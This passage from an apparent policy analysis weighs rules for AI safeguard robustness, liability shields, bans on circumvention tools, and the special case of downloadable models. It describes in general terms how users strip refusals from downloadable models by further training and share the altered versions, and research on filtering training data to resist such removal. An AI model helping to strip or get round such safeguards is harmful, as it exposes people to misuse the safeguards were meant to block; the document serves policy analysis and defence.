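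The numbers depend on invented assumptions, so the ranking of the rules is more informative than the size of the differences between them. The robustness duty ranks first only if a regulator can tell whether a developer has complied. The British measurements show that checking this takes skilled people several hours for each kind of misuse, and those people need permission to attack the system. A robustness duty therefore works best with a research safe harbour, and neither requires a ban on circumvention by users.

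### Does a fixed standard become a ceiling?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, opposes the AI Kill Switch Act partly because he expects companies to do no more than a legal standard requires. He told Reason that regulation can create "a sort of false baseline of safety" that replaces competition between companies to be the safest.

In the model, too, a developer will often stop exactly at the standard. Whether that is a loss depends on what it would have built without the standard. The developer in the table would have built 0.41, so stopping at 0.7 is an improvement. A company that bears the whole loss would have built 1.61, and a standard of 0.7 gives it no reason to build less.

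The company does have a reason to reduce robustness to the standard if meeting the standard protects it from lawsuits. If reaching 0.8 cuts its share of the loss from 100% to 20%, it reduces robustness from 1.61 to 0.8, and circumvention rises from 20% to 45%. Thierer's objection therefore applies mainly to standards that come with a liability shield. A legislature can avoid most of the problem by treating compliance as evidence of care but letting a jury find that evidence insufficient. If it offers a shield, it has to set the standard above what careful developers already do.

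Thierer is also right that standards become outdated. Thieves eventually learned to get past European immobilisers, and AI safeguards are likely to become outdated much faster. A rule that specified a particular filter could be obsolete before it came into force. The European code requires safeguards to be sufficiently robust under attack. That standard rises as attacks improve, but developers can't know in advance exactly how robust their safeguards must be. Regular tests against current attacks, with a published pass mark, would give them more certainty.

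Competition on safety has so far produced uneven results. In the institute's tests, only a few models had the strongest protection, and only against a few kinds of misuse. xAI released an image tool that lacked safeguards its rivals had. Similarly, most carmakers in the American market fitted immobilisers without being legally required to, but Kia and Hyundai mostly didn't. A standard is most useful for the companies that do least, even if it doesn't affect the leaders.

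### Models that people can download

All of these rules have less effect on downloadable models, because the developer can't fix the copies that people already have. A new fine or research finding can affect only the next version.

A ban on the act of circumvention would be almost impossible to enforce against people who remove refusals on their own computers. A ban on tools would have more targets, because people who remove a model's refusals often publish the altered version for others who lack the skill to do it themselves. Public websites host many of these versions, and a ban on distributing them could make them harder to find, though copies would remain available from sites abroad. The ban would also affect legitimate researchers and companies that modify models for their own purposes, so it would need a narrow definition.

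The developer's decisions before release matter most. The European code calls for developers to consider how they distribute a model when they judge whether its safeguards are robust enough. A meaningful test of a downloadable model has to let the attacker train it further, because real users can, and ordinary refusals do badly on such a test.

Some safeguards are harder to remove. In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and the UK AI Security Institute removed material about biological threats from models' training data. The resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such material, far more than models with safeguards added later. However, the models were fairly small, and they could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in the conversation.

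A strict duty could persuade a developer not to release a model for download. The AI Kill Switch Act would discourage release the most, because no developer can switch off copies on other people's computers. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can still repair it, but outside researchers lose a copy they could test without an account or anyone's permission. For models that could help with biological weapons, losing the ability to repair them is probably worse than losing that independent testing. The case for a strict duty is much less clear for weaker models, since people can already download comparable ones and no later law can recall them.
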